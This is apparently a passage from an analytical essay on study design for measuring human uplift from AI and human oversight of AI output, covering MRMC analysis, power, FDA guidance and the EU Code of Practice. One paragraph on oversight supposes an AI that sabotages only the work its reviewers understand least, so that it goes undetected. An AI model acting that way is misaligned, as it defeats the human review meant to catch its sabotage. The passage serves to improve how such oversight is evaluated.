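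The other reply is that researchers can estimate the upper tail directly by looking at the people who gain most. An MRMC study does measure how much true gains vary between readers. In the hypothetical study, if the average gain is five points and gains follow a normal distribution, about one reader in 40 would gain more than 17 points. But with 12 readers, both the spread and the shape of the distribution are very uncertain, and there is a 54% chance that a random group of 12 includes nobody from the top 5%.

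With 120 readers, that chance almost disappears. But each reader judges only ten cases, so luck strongly affects individual results. True differences between readers would account for only 12% of the variance in measured gains. On average, a reader who appeared to gain 40 points more than the others would really gain only about five points more. Raising the 12% to 80% would take 300 cases per reader, or 72,000 readings across 120 readers and two conditions.

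The design that best estimates the average isn't the best one for finding exceptional users. Finding them reliably requires many readers and many cases. A set of short questions might provide both, but laboratory work lasting weeks can't. If each person works in only one condition, as in Active Site's trial, researchers can't observe any individual's gain and can only compare the best results in the two groups.

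A developer worried about the most capable users can instead recruit strong participants and give them training, time and a reward for success. Such a test can prove that something is possible, but it can't show how many people could do it. The EU code sets a similar standard for tests of the model itself, requiring evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario. A large average gain in a well-designed study is good evidence that a model adds to the danger, while a small gain is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

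In oversight, averaging over readers causes less trouble than averaging over cases. If a developer assigns each output to whichever reviewer is free, the team's detection rate depends on how well the average reviewer performs. But if an AI sabotaged only the work its reviewers understood least, they would detect the sabotage at a much lower rate than the study had found.

### What regulators and standards require

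For detection software, the FDA recommends an MRMC analysis and can keep a product off the market if the evidence is inadequate. For frontier AI, the proposed standards for human studies are less specific, and the developer itself decides whether to release the model:

| Source | Who has to follow it | Analysis across both people and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **FDA guidance, 2022** | Nobody, but companies need FDA clearance | Recommended |
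| **33 guidelines for AI trials, 2026** | Nobody | Not required |
| **Proposals by Vaccaro and colleagues** | Nobody | Not required |
| **EU code of practice, 2025** | Companies that sign it | Not required |
| **NIST's statistical models, 2026** | Nobody | Covers questions, but no human participants |

The 33 guidelines come from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which offers them as a starting point for future standards. They cover participants in detail. Under them, researchers should measure people's skill with AI before assigning them to groups, report how much the effect varies between individuals and plan in advance which subgroups to compare. Researchers should also define the tasks to which a result applies, with the warning that a single coding task can't represent programming ability. But they need not sample tasks from a wider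 population or include the variation between tasks in the uncertainty interval.

They do recommend a stricter threshold for new claims about AI's effects, p < 0.005 instead of p < 0.05. But a stricter threshold doesn't make up for leaving out a source of variation. In the hypothetical study, an analyst who applied it but treated the 1,200 pairs as independent would report a margin of about 4.8 points. The correct margin with ten cases is 12.8 points, even at the ordinary threshold.

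In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro and colleagues focus on the risk of missing a harmful effect. They want each study to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also want developers to test whether an effect is small enough to be acceptable, rather than treat a non-significant result as reassurance. Both proposals are sensible and needed. Four of the nine earlier studies in their review didn't report how many people took part.

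The chance of detecting an effect depends on the number of tasks as well as the number of people. If the study had 120 readers and ten cases, a researcher who assumed that all reader-case pairs were independent would expect a 95% chance of detecting a six-point gain. With a correct analysis, the chance would be about 15%.

Because researchers can't ethically ask people to build weapons, Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring harmless tasks for similarity to the dangerous ones and testing whether results on one task predict results on another. This could show which tasks a study represents, which neither an MRMC analysis nor a crossed model can establish. A developer would still need an interval that reflects how few tasks it tested.

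Their main measure, the score with AI divided by the score without it, can also mislead when success is rare. If some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. But suppose 1% of people would succeed with or without AI. A control group of 30 would have a 74% chance of containing no successes, and a single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite. The difference in success rates, reported with its interval, is a safer measure.

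The EU code has more force than either set of proposals. Signing is voluntary, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but the code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. From August 2026, the Commission can request information, gain access to models or order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

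*Code of Practice*, whose text Zacherl (2025) reproduces, requires companies that sign it to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market, but they don't have to wait for approval. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them, much as Harrison.ai wanted manufacturers to judge their own evidence.

The code requires evaluations to be accurate in the test setting, informative about the world outside it, and reproducible. It gives large enough samples and measures of statistical power as examples of how to show accuracy, and a diverse test environment as one way to support wider conclusions. A company could satisfy all of this by testing many people on a few tasks and reporting an interval that treats the tasks as fixed. If the code also required companies to state the number of people and tasks, and whether the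 analysis treats each as random, the AI Office could at least see how far the result applies.

Companies must normally have independent evaluators test the model too. One exception resembles the FDA's comparison with products already on sale. A company may skip external testing for a particular risk if its model is at least as safe as an accepted reference model. To show this, it must find no materially different way for the model to cause harm, no higher scores on relevant benchmarks and no known differences that would add to the risk. This comparison doesn't require human participants, so it could miss that one model helps people more than another with the same scores.

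Time is another obstacle. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a crossover study, a four-week gap between readings would use up that minimum, leaving no time to recruit reviewers or plant flaws. Developers could prepare reviewers and cases in advance, or use a design in which each reviewer judges each case only once.
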